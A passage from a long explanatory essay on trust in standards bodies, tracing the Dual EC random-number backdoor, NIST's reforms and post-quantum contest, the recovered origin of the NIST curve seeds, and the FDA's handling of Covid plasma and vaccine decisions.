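The NSA has more cryptographers than anyone else. Part of its job is to protect American information, but it also reads foreign communications, and a hidden weakness in a popular standard would be very useful for that. After the Dual EC scandal, VCAT, NIST's main outside advisory board, reviewed NIST's work in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). In his contribution, Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten gave examples of the NSA both strengthening and weakening a standard. In the 1970s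 the agency improved the internal tables of the Data Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher. It also argued for cutting the cipher's key from 64 bits to 56, which made it 256 times easier to try every key.

A 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA went further than the law. It required a joint working group to review NIST's planned security techniques before NIST made them public. If the two agencies still disagreed after 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of commerce and defense, and NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. Felten thought that if anyone had read this as giving the NSA a veto, the veto would have been inappropriate and possibly contrary to the law. The agencies replaced the memorandum in 2010, four years after NIST approved Dual EC.

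### The algorithm and its trapdoor

Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation. Mathematicians have a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding together *s* copies of a point Q gives the point *s*Q. A computer can do this quickly even when *s* has 256 bits, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from Q and *s*Q.

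The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. Writing x(R) for the x-coordinate of a point R, each step does two things:

- The state updates as s(i) = x(s(i−1)P).
- The output is x(s(i)Q) with its top 16 bits removed.

On the smallest of the three curves in the standard, the state has 256 bits and each output has 240.

Now suppose that someone knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. That person can predict the generator from a single full output:

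1. Try all 65,536 possible values of the 16 missing bits.
2. For each, use the curve's equation to find a matching y. About half the candidates have none, which leaves roughly 32,768 possible points R, one of which is s(i)Q.
3. Multiply each R by *d*. For the correct one, *d*R = *d*s(i)Q = s(i)P, and the x-coordinate of that point is the generator's next state.
4. Use each candidate state to calculate the next output, and discard the candidates that don't match what the target sends.

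Two more bytes of output usually reduce the list to one or two candidates. Anyone without *d* has to reverse the multiplication, which is infeasible.

Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng* that a suitable *d* exists for every choice of P and Q on these curves. The danger depends on whether anyone knows *d*. A designer who multiplies one point by a secret number to get the other will know it. If the designer instead runs a published seed through a scrambling function and uses the result as Q, nobody knows *d*, and outsiders can repeat the calculation to check. NIST did not explain in the standard how Q was chosen.

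### A version with small numbers

Powers modulo 23, meaning the remainders left after dividing them by 23, behave similarly. If Q = 5 and *d* = 3, then P = 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. In this version, a state *s* produces the output 5ˢ and the next state 10ˢ, and the generator removes no bits.

If the state is 4, the output is 5⁴ = 625, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. The next state is 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves 18. Someone who sees only the output and knows that *d* is 3 can calculate 4³ = 64, which also leaves 18. This works because 5³ leaves 10, so (5ˢ)³ = (5³)ˢ leaves the same remainder as 10ˢ.

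| State | Public output | Next state | Output cubed, modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 18 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 11 | 20 | 20 |

The holder of *d* needs only the first output to predict all the others. With numbers this small, anyone else could find the state by trying 22 possibilities, but a 256-bit curve has far too many to try.

### What NIST knew before it approved Dual EC

The NSA submitted Dual EC to a committee writing a random number standard for the US financial industry, and NIST adapted the committee's text for its own standard. NIST's document listed two of its own employees as authors, and Bernstein and colleagues found nothing published at the time that named the NSA as the source. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved a draft international standard that did not include Dual EC. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page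 replacement that included Dual EC, and the international body published a standard with the algorithm in 2005.

John Kelsey, one of NIST's two authors, knew he lacked the expertise to assess the algorithm's security. In an internal draft on the subject, he wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood it. In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone with that private key could calculate *d*. Johnson added that Q could have come from a more open procedure, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he hadn't understood why this mattered.

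By January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the trapdoor. They applied for a patent on ways to use it and to prevent it. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the same problem to the financial standards committee that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted devices already using them to qualify for government certification.

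NIST compromised by adding an appendix that explained how users could generate their own points, but it advised them to use the original ones. Its testing program certified only products that used the original points, so a company that wanted to sell certified products to the government had to give up the safeguard. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the review panel, thought the NSA's argument about existing devices was very weak. Two machines can communicate without using the same random number generator, so NIST could have allowed other points without disrupting any device.

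Other researchers found a separate problem in 2006. The output was not quite random. Each 240-bit output is missing 16 bits, which can be filled in 65,536 ways. On average, 32,768 of these are valid and could have produced the output, but the number typically varies by about 128, or 0.4%. Outputs with more valid completions appear slightly more often. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, told NIST in March that the practical impact was modest but that such a flaw was unacceptable in a generator of this kind. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved his attack and called the generator insecure.

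The obvious repair was to remove more bits, which would have averaged out the differences and closed the trapdoor. With 128 bits missing instead of 16, the holder of *d* would have had to try 3.4 × 10³⁸ candidates. According to Felten, the NSA maintained that no repair was necessary, and NIST accepted this. NIST published the standard in June 2006 with the bias intact.

When NIST later posted the public comments online, it left out both papers. They had arrived after the February 1 deadline, but Bernstein and colleagues found that NIST had acted on other late comments.

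### The 2007 demonstration and NIST's reply

A revision in March 2007 made the trapdoor more useful. Software could mix extra information, such as the time, into the state before each request for random numbers. In the 2006 version, this mixing often prevented the holder of *d* from using the trapdoor, even if they could guess the extra information. The revision updated the state again after each request, so a holder of *d* who guessed the information could now use the trapdoor. The official reason for the extra update was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler change would have protected them better without restoring the trapdoor. None of the attacks that researchers later tested depended on this revision, so it is weaker evidence of a plan than it first appears.

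In August 2007 Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow described the trapdoor in a short talk at a major cryptography conference. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of putting it there on purpose. In November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* never to use Dual EC.

NIST replied to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had, or ever would have, the secret numbers, and that it would not withdraw the algorithm. This reversed the burden of proof, because users need evidence that nobody can predict a generator's output, and NIST had none. Preneel called the reply evasive, since NIST could have investigated who had generated the points and told the public. The reply also did not mention what Johnson had told Kelsey three years earlier.

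### How Dual EC reached real products

By the end of 2007 most academic cryptographers had dismissed the algorithm. It was far slower than the three other generators in the same NIST standard. Yet more than 50 products that passed NIST's testing program included it, and the American company RSA made it the default in BSAFE, its toolkit for software developers.

Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said in 2014 that most of the remaining customers for RSA's encryption tools were federal agencies and their suppliers, and that the default helped it meet government certification requirements. NIST's approval had at least made the choice respectable. RSA warned developers to stop using the default only in September 2013 (Green, *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG*, 2013).

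Juniper Networks put Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls in 2008, with its own Q instead of the NSA's. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorized code in the firewalls' software. Someone had replaced Juniper's Q, and whoever chose the new one could decrypt private connections that passed through the firewalls. Juniper had said in 2013 that it protected itself by running Dual EC's output through a second generator. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) that a programming error had disabled this protection. They put their own Q into a real device and decrypted a connection just by listening to it.

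The Juniper case shows that Dual EC was dangerous even if the NSA never kept *d*. The intruder only had to change one constant, not break the algorithm. Felten had warned in 2014 that letting companies choose their own points would create this opportunity for a dishonest company or employee.

### The cost of an attack

For years it was unclear whether the trapdoor would work against ordinary web traffic, because a web connection reveals only a few random bytes. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) tested it on four software libraries that encrypt such traffic. They did not know the real secret number *d*, so they replaced the standard points with ones for which they had chosen *d* themselves. They then recorded connections and tried to decrypt them on a cluster of 16 processors.

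| Software | Longest time needed |
|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C and C++ | 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, using earlier connections | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, using one connection | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL after a repair, easiest case | 1 second |
| OpenSSL after a repair, harder cases | 83 minutes or more |

Small programming decisions account for most of the differences in how hard the attacks are. The Java version of BSAFE reveals 28 consecutive bytes of output, two short of a full block. The attacker must guess the missing two, which multiplies the work by 65,536. The C version reveals more than 30 consecutive bytes, so the attack is almost instantaneous. Except in the harder OpenSSL cases, each attack typically used less than a dollar's worth of electricity. An attacker could also record traffic and decrypt it years later.

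OpenSSL needed a repair because its version of Dual EC shut down whenever anyone tried to use it. The government's testing program had certified it anyway, and the fault suggests that few people, if any, had ever turned it on. Checkoway and colleagues also scanned the internet and found the signature of RSA's Java library on only 386 of 8 million web servers. The scan covered only one product and one type of connection, so it cannot rule out wider use, but it gives no sign that the trapdoor exposed a large share of web traffic.

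In 2008 an NSA employee, Margaret Salter, co-wrote a proposal called Extended Random, under which browsers and servers would exchange longer public random numbers. The proposal cited a Defense Department request and gave a reason that Bernstein and colleagues found unconvincing. It would have given the holder of *d* the missing bytes. The internet's standards body never adopted it. RSA's Java library contained code for it, but the code was switched off in the version the researchers tested.

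### The Snowden documents and NIST's withdrawal

On September 5, 2013, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a program to make commercial encryption easier to break. One of the program's stated aims was to influence standards. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers had described in 2007.

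Five days later NIST strongly advised everyone to stop using Dual EC and reopened the standard for public comment. In April 2014 it removed the algorithm from the draft of its revised standard and told users to switch to one of the other three generators. NIST insisted that it would never deliberately weaken a standard.

The new information concerned the NSA's intentions, since the mathematics had not changed since 2007. NIST should never have let its decision depend on those intentions, because it did not need to know them to decide whether an algorithm that could have a trapdoor should be approved. NIST staff later told the review panel that they should have asked that question, but had instead asked whether they believed there was a trapdoor.

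### What the outside review found

NIST's director asked the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT) to arrange the review, and VCAT appointed seven experts. Federal rules on advisory committees prevented them from issuing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one. VCAT published all seven with its own conclusions on July 14, 2014, so readers could see where the experts disagreed.

The review had serious limits. The panel held two conference calls and a one-day meeting. The NSA sent nobody, and the panel could see the agency's correspondence with NIST only after the agency had cleared it. Preneel noted that he had not seen the original internal documents. NIST later posted a large collection of emails, presentations and meeting notes, listed in its *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016), so other people could check its account.

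The experts broadly agreed on three causes. First, NIST had too few cryptographers, and according to Felten none specialized in elliptic curves when it was considering Dual EC. Its staff therefore concentrated on the generators they understood and deferred to the NSA on Dual EC. Second, NIST kept poor records of who had raised concerns and how it had dealt with them. Third, it had worked through an insular industry committee whose drafts were hard for outsiders to get, which made the first two problems worse.

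The poor records also made it harder for NIST to clear its name, because it had too few documents to prove it had made an honest mistake. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but could not tell whether anyone had pressured its staff or whether NIST had been complicit. Ellen Richey, a risk executive at Visa, found NIST's explanation plausible but could not rule out others. Felten believed NIST had acted in good faith, and Vint Cerf of Google thought its staff were probably too hard on themselves.

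The experts disagreed more about the NSA.

| Expert | Did Dual EC contain a trapdoor? | What should NIST do about NSA advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Vint Cerf, Google | It had the potential for one | Allow no veto or coercion |
| Edward Felten, Princeton | Highly likely | Use it, but don't defer on security |
| Steve Lipner, Microsoft | No clear sign of deliberate weakening | Seek it, and have the expertise to reject it |
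| Bart Preneel, KU Leuven | The points were "likely compromised" | Ideally, end the duty to coordinate |
| Ellen Richey, Visa | Gave no verdict | Treat it as a conflict of interest |
| Ron Rivest, MIT | Almost certainly | Rely on it far less, and put all of it on the public record |
| Fran Schrotter, American National Standards Institute | Gave no verdict | Explain the duty to consult in written rules |

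Rivest, who co-invented one of the most widely used encryption methods, wanted the largest changes. He suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether it knew of weaknesses in any other standard. If the agency refused to answer, NIST would replace standards with substantial NSA input unless they had an independent proof of security. VCAT, more cautious, urged NIST to hire more experts, work more openly and be able to reject the NSA's advice. It also urged NIST to ask for changes to the consultation requirement where it hindered NIST's work. In the following years NIST rewrote its procedures.

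### What is proved and what is inferred

Dual EC certainly could have a trapdoor, because there is a known mathematical method for building one, and one worked in the 2014 tests. The documents also show that the NSA supplied the algorithm and its points, and that people at NIST and on the industry committee knew by 2005 that a trapdoor was possible.

Nobody outside the NSA has shown that it kept *d* or used it. The case against the agency rests on several facts that fit together: Johnson's email about the NSA's objection to a more open procedure, the refusal to certify other points, the reported payment to RSA, and the leaked description of a program to weaken standards. In *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, the cryptographer Matthew Green remarks that people who study such cases never get absolute proof, because some innocent explanation can always be made to fit. He still considers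 the trapdoor effectively confirmed.

In May 2014, Richard George, a former technical director in the NSA's defensive branch, said that the NSA had wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and had been happy for others to use different points. His account is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA, and in practice the certification rules stopped companies from using other points. The NSA's own use of the algorithm is not good evidence of innocence, since a trapdoor does not endanger its owner while the key stays secret. George also said that nobody had shown the attack working in real life with their own points, but Checkoway and colleagues had posted such a demonstration the month before.

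The NSA could prove that it has the secret number *d* by publishing it, because anyone could multiply Q by *d* and check that the result was P. It would struggle to prove that it does not have *d*. If it generated Q the way Johnson described, it once had the number, and it cannot show outsiders that it destroyed every copy.

Felten argued that NIST should not have approved the algorithm even if the NSA had deserved complete trust, because the mere appearance of a trapdoor discouraged people from using NIST's standards. Rivest thought that few users had probably been harmed but that NIST's reputation had suffered considerably. People now had reason to doubt every standard on which the NSA had advised, including a set of elliptic curves that the NSA had generated from unexplained seed numbers.

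## How NIST rebuilt trust in its cryptographic standards, 2014 to 2026

Even after dropping Dual EC, NIST could not prove that its other standards were free of hidden weaknesses, so most of its reforms concerned how it would choose future algorithms.

### What NIST promised and what it did

Progress was slow at first. *NIST Cryptographic Standards Program* (Romine, 2014) listed one new hire, one guest researcher and one faculty appointment, whereas Rivest had suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers. In early 2015 NIST answered the review point by point and reported an extra $6 million for cryptography and related work. It completed its new rules in March 2016.

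| Reform | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove Dual EC | The revised standard of June 2015 left it out |
| Withdraw outdated standards | NIST withdrew six in 2015, including one for encryption to which the government held spare keys |
| Explain constants | The 2016 rules require every new specification to say where its constants came from |
| Disclose the NSA's role | The 2016 rules require NIST to credit the NSA's designs and post its comments on public drafts |
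| Create an appeals procedure | NIST promised one in 2015, but the 2016 rules have no section on appeals |
| Generate new elliptic curves in public | NIST kept its old curves and in 2023 approved some that outsiders had designed |

The rule on constants would have stopped Dual EC, because the NSA had refused to allow public discussion of where the point Q came from. The rule on the NSA is weaker. According to NIST's 2016 process document, the two agencies' technical staff meet every month, and NIST must acknowledge contributions that "significantly affect the content" of a standard, but NIST decides which contributions do. NIST also promised to review the document every five years. In August 2025 its website still listed only the 2016 edition, though NIST may have reviewed it and changed nothing.

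### A contest that outsiders could check

The main test of the reforms was a contest to replace much of the encryption that protects the internet. A large enough quantum computer could recover *s* from the points Q and *s*Q, which ordinary computers cannot do, and this would break elliptic curve cryptography. It would also break RSA, the other common system. The threat matters even before such a machine exists, because a spy can record traffic today and decrypt it later.

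In December 2016 NIST invited anyone in the world to submit *post-quantum* algorithms, which run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum computers. It wanted methods for agreeing on secret keys and for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Entrants had to publish a full specification, working code and their own analysis of possible attacks. Anyone could then try to break the entries. NIST held conferences, ran a public mailing list and published the reasons for its decisions after each round.

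| Date | What remained |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | 69 complete entries, out of 82 submitted |
| January 2019 | 26 |
| July 2020 | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | 4 winners, and 4 others kept for more study |
| August 2024 | 3 published standards |

The most important standard is ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on keys. It is a revised version of Kyber, an entry whose designers worked mostly in Europe. Kyber hides a secret in a set of linear equations by adding small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could solve the equations with school algebra. The other two standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are for signatures.

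The contest's value is clearest with Rainbow, one of three finalists for signatures. A Rainbow public key is a system of quadratic equations with a hidden structure that lets the owner solve it. Forgers, who don't know the structure, were supposed to be unable to do so. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a Belgian cryptographer at IBM, published a way to uncover the structure. His attack took an average of 53 hours on a laptop to recover the secret key for the smallest version in Rainbow's second-round submission, and NIST did not select Rainbow.

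Nobody had to trust Beullens or NIST to accept this result. If an attacker claims to have recovered a secret key, anyone can ask for a signature made with it and quickly check that signature. As in Morris's model of advisers who worry about their reputation, people have little reason to suspect motives when they can verify the evidence themselves.

Surviving the contest is weaker evidence of an algorithm's security than failing is of its insecurity. SIKE, another method for agreeing on keys, was one of four entries NIST kept for more study in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack used a theorem from 1997. Experts had studied the idea behind SIKE for more than a decade without noticing that the theorem applied.

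AI models have since begun finding attacks too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a signature scheme that had reached the third round of a later NIST contest. Halving a 128-bit key would cut the number of possibilities from about 3.4 × 10³⁸ to 1.8 × 10¹⁹. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Anthropic published demonstration code with its paper, so NIST could check the attack itself.

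A contest can partly replace trust in its host, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 30% of entries have a fatal flaw and outsiders find 80% of those flaws. The chance that a surviving entry is flawed is then 0.06/0.76, or 7.9%, and a user can calculate that without judging NIST's honesty. But if four entries survive, there is a 28% chance that at least one is flawed, and a dishonest host that secretly knew which one could choose it. A contest therefore protects users much less against a host that knows more than everyone else, as many people suspect the NSA does.

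### The dispute over Kyber-512

NIST also had to use its own judgment to choose among the entries nobody had broken. Daniel Bernstein, one of the cryptographers who had investigated Dual EC, suspected that the NSA had influenced the choice. In March 2022 he filed a Freedom of Information Act request for NIST's records of its dealings with the NSA, and in August he sued NIST for not producing them. NIST then released documents in batches, and Bernstein argued that they showed more NSA involvement than NIST had admitted. NIST had disclosed its monthly meetings with the NSA in advance, in its rules. Under those rules, NIST consults the NSA but makes its own decisions, though outsiders still can't see most of what the two agencies say to each other.

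In October 2023 Bernstein accused NIST of overstating the security of Kyber-512, the smallest version. NIST required that version to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. An attacker has to do calculations and also move huge amounts of data in and out of memory. Bernstein said that when NIST estimated the total work, it multiplied two amounts that it should have added.

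Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack takes a million steps. Each step needs 1,000 operations of calculation plus a memory lookup that takes as much work as another 1,000, so the total is 2 billion operations. Someone who multiplies the two figures for each step instead of adding them gets a trillion, which makes the attack look 500 times as hard as it is.

Dustin Moody, who led the contest for NIST, told *New Scientist* that NIST disagreed with Bernstein's analysis, that the question had no scientifically certain answer, and that intelligent people could differ on it. His reply is reasonable about the estimate as a whole, since nobody knows exactly how much memory use would add to the difficulty of an attack of that size, but it does not address Bernstein's specific complaint about arithmetic. Bernstein also had a stake in the contest, having helped design both NTRU Prime, which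 lost to Kyber, and the winner that became SLH-DSA.

The dispute has had little practical effect because NIST recommends the larger ML-KEM-768 by default. Bernstein could make his case in detail because NIST had explained its estimate on the public mailing list. In 2005, by contrast, most users of Dual EC had no way to learn that anyone had objected.

### What web traffic shows

Post-quantum encryption has spread quickly since 2024. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, found that support among the browsers and other programs that connect to it grew from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) used Cloudflare's data to calculate that post-quantum encryption protected 57.3% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier. That figure includes bots, so the lower percentage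 does not mean that use has fallen since February.

Hardly any of the people counted in these numbers chose NIST's algorithm themselves. Google and Apple turned it on in their software, and Cloudflare turned it on for every site it serves. Dual EC also spread by default, in RSA's toolkit, but most academic cryptographers had dismissed it by 2007. In contrast, engineers at competing companies picked ML-KEM when they could read several years of published attempts to break Kyber. Government orders also explain some of the adoption. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466* mentions a US executive order that sets a 2030 deadline for the change.

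Companies have also limited what they would lose if NIST turned out to be wrong. The usual method, X25519MLKEM768, combines ML-KEM with an older system based on Curve25519, an elliptic curve that Bernstein designed. An eavesdropper has to break both systems. If ML-KEM had a trapdoor, users would be about as safe as they were before they adopted it. The traffic figures are good evidence that engineers consider ML-KEM worth having, but not that they would rely on it alone. In 2025 Bernstein opposed a proposal at the internet's standards body to let web connections use ML-KEM by itself.

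### Simon, Speck and other countries' choices

The NSA has found it harder than NIST to regain trust. In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for devices with little computing power, and in 2014 the United States proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) quotes Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate to ISO, as saying "I don't trust the designers". Even Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, told Menn that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent".

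The delegates also had technical complaints. Designers normally explain which attacks they tried and why they think the cipher resists them. The NSA gave no such explanation until 2017, and then it mostly cited other people's research. Ciphers like Simon repeat a scrambling step many times, and their *security margin* is the share of those steps that the best known attack can't reach. The NSA said the margins averaged about 30% and never fell below 25%. When delegates combined the figures in the NSA's own paper, they got less than 30% for nine of Simon's ten versions, and 12.5% for the worst. The NSA replied that the delegates had misread a deliberately cautious estimate, and it halved that estimate.

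At a meeting in October 2017, the NSA's representatives refused to say whether the agency knew of unpublished attacks on the ciphers Simon and Speck. In a paper for the ISO working group, the NSA did attest that it knew of no technique for exploiting the ciphers, but outsiders could not check this. In April 2018, eight of the sixteen countries at a meeting voted to cancel the project to standardize them, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group said its decision was not a judgment that the ciphers were insecure. ISO still published standards that November for using both ciphers in radio identification tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*.

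NIST meanwhile ran an open contest for ciphers that do the same job. It received 57 entries and in 2023 chose Ascon, which was designed mainly by researchers in Austria. The choice caused no comparable revolt. Ascon also had a stronger technical record, so the comparison does not show how much the open process mattered. Still, a US agency could get a cipher accepted after the Snowden leaks if outsiders had designed it and published the reasons for trusting it.

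Other governments have made their own post-quantum choices. Germany's information security agency recommends FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece, two slower and more conservative contest entries that NIST did not standardize, mostly because it is more willing to give up speed for safety. It also accepts ML-KEM. South Korea held its own contest and announced four winners in January 2025. China, which has long preferred its own ciphers, asked for proposals for its own algorithms the following month, and would probably have done so even if Dual EC had never existed. These decisions are weak evidence about NIST's reputation, but less of the world now depends on NIST's standards because of them.

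### The origin of the curve seeds

The reforms applied to new standards and could not explain constants from the 1990s. NIST's older elliptic curves, which it adopted in 2000, have the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*)

for a large prime number *p*. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains that nearly every value of *b* should be safe, as far as anyone knows, but that someone could in principle pick a weak one on purpose. To rule this out, the NSA derived *b* by putting a "seed" number through a scrambling function, or *hash function*, a safeguard that Dual EC's point Q lacked. But the NSA never told the public where the seeds came from.

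Without that information, the hash gives limited protection. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could have tried about a million seeds and published one that led to a weak curve. The published calculation would have looked the same as an honest one. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) estimates how much computation such sabotage would take. In *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016), written after the Snowden leaks, Bernstein and Lange described to NIST how the news about Dual EC had raised suspicion of its other standards.

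Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had produced the seeds, told Bernstein by email that he had hashed a joke sentence, something like a request for a raise for himself and a colleague. He could not remember the wording, and he died in 2023. People tried many phrases without success. That October, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered $12,288 for the original sentence.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced the solution on October 16, 2026. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an employee had given the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke sentence, and that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. Human searchers had relied on Solinas's honest but mistaken memory. According to Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery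 means*, Claude instead tested whether the seeds looked like the output of an ordinary 1990s random number generator.

They did. The generator, called drand48, keeps a 48-bit state and updates it with one line of arithmetic:

new state = (25,214,903,917 × old state + 11) mod 2⁴⁸

This is useless for security because it runs backwards as easily as forwards. Claude recovered the states behind the seeds and traced them back to their starting values, which were clock readings. The NSA's program had apparently worked like this:

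1. Start the generator with the current time, in seconds since the beginning of 1970.
2. Take 20 bytes of output as a candidate seed.
3. Hash the seed, calculate *b*, and test whether the curve meets the standard's requirements.
4. If it does not, take the next 20 bytes and try again.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the program, which produced the published seeds.

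| Curve | Starting time (UTC) | Candidate that became the seed | Usable candidates skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | May 18, 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
| P-521 | August 8, 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
| P-256 | August 16, 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | August 30, 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | April 3, 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

The match is too unlikely to be a coincidence. The generator accepts about 4.3 billion starting times, and even with 8,192 candidates for each, the chance that any would equal a given 160-bit seed is about 1 in 4 × 10³⁴. Anyone can run the program to check the match without having to trust Anthropic, the NSA or Valsorda.

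The discovery greatly limits what the NSA could have done. The agency might have tried many clock readings and kept one it liked, but 1997 and 1998 contain only 63 million seconds. If it could choose among the first 16 usable candidates for each second, it had about a billion possible seeds. The method of sabotaging a curve that Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017 relied on about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds, a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the discovery rules out their method.

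The discovery does not rule out a secret weakness that affects, say, one curve in a million. In 2015 the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had already found it implausible that the NSA had exploited a weakness that outside researchers had missed for more than 15 years, and another decade has passed since. It is still unclear why the program skipped four usable candidates. Valsorda suggests a bug, among other possibilities. Most of the curves' base points, the fixed points from which users calculate their public keys, also remain unexplained. The discovery has no bearing on Dual EC, whose point Q came from elsewhere.

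Anthropic acknowledges that most researchers already trusted the curves, so the finding probably changed few expert opinions about their safety. But it does show that the NSA could easily have avoided the suspicion by publishing a short program and a few clock readings in 2000, which would have let anyone check the seeds. Valsorda now recommends NIST's curves over Bernstein's Curve25519, though post-quantum signatures are about to replace both.

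## US health agencies and rival sources of vaccine advice, 2020 to 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, blundered publicly over a Covid treatment in August 2020. It then had less than four months to rebuild its reputation before deciding on the first Covid vaccine, whereas NIST had a decade. The FDA handled the vaccine decision well, but trust in federal health agencies still fell, and in 2025 some of the agencies' harshest critics took charge of them.

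### A wrong number about plasma

On August 23, 2020, the evening before the Republican convention opened, President Trump announced that the FDA had authorized convalescent plasma, a blood product with antibodies from people who have recovered from Covid. Stephen Hahn, the head of the FDA, said plasma would have saved 35 out of 100 sick people.

The number came from a Mayo Clinic study of hospital patients who had all received plasma. Within a week, 13.7% of those given plasma with few antibodies had died, compared with 8.9% of those given plasma with many. The risk of death was lower by 4.8 percentage points in absolute terms, or about 5 lives per 100 patients, and by 35% in relative terms, because 4.8 is 35% of 13.7. Hahn's version was impossible, since only about 14 of every 100 patients in the worse-off group had died that week.

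Even the figure of 5 lives was uncertain, because the study had no untreated patients and doctors had not assigned the plasma at random. A later British trial randomly assigned more than 11,000 hospital patients to receive plasma or not, and 24% of each group died within four weeks.

Hahn admitted the next day that the criticism was "entirely justified" and that he should have described the reduction as relative. In the experiments on apologies, admitting fault worked best when the fault was ignorance. But the day before the announcement, Trump had accused the FDA of delaying treatments and vaccines until after the November election. Many people therefore suspected that Hahn had exaggerated to please the president, and he could not dispel that suspicion by apologizing for a statistical error.

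### Publishing the vaccine rules in advance

In September 2020, 62% of Americans told KFF, a health research organization, that they worried political pressure would make the FDA rush a vaccine. Under one of the criteria the agency had published in June, a vaccine had to prevent at least 50% of cases compared with a placebo, with enough data to make it unlikely that the true figure was below 30%.

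The FDA also wanted companies to follow at least half of the volunteers for two months after their last dose, since most serious side effects appear within weeks. The White House held up this rule, then approved it after the FDA published it on October 6 in briefing papers for an advisory meeting. Trump called it a "political hit job", because it made a decision before the election practically impossible. Pfizer, the leading company, applied for authorization on November 20.

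The FDA published its own analysis of Pfizer's data on December 8, 2020. Two days later, its outside advisers debated the data in a meeting streamed publicly online and voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, in favor of authorizing the vaccine. The FDA authorized it the next day. *The Washington Post* reported that the White House chief of staff had told FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn to authorize it by that evening or resign, which Hahn disputed. The criteria, the data and the vote were already public by then, so a threat could have changed the timing by a few hours but could not have changed the finding.

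The vaccine result also shows why a fair report gives both kinds of risk reduction.

| | Comparison group | Treated group | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma: deaths within a week | 13.7% | 8.9% | 35% | 4.8 points |
| Pfizer vaccine: Covid cases during the trial | 0.88% | 0.04% | 95% | 0.84 points |

Hahn had overstated plasma's benefit by treating a relative reduction as an absolute one. Opponents of the vaccine later made it look useless by quoting only the absolute reduction, which was small because few people in either group caught Covid during the few months of the trial.

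The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would probably or definitely take a Covid vaccine rose from 51% in September to 60% in late November. The FDA's openness may have helped, but the strong trial results and the end of the election campaign may have helped too.

### Two explanations for the loss of trust

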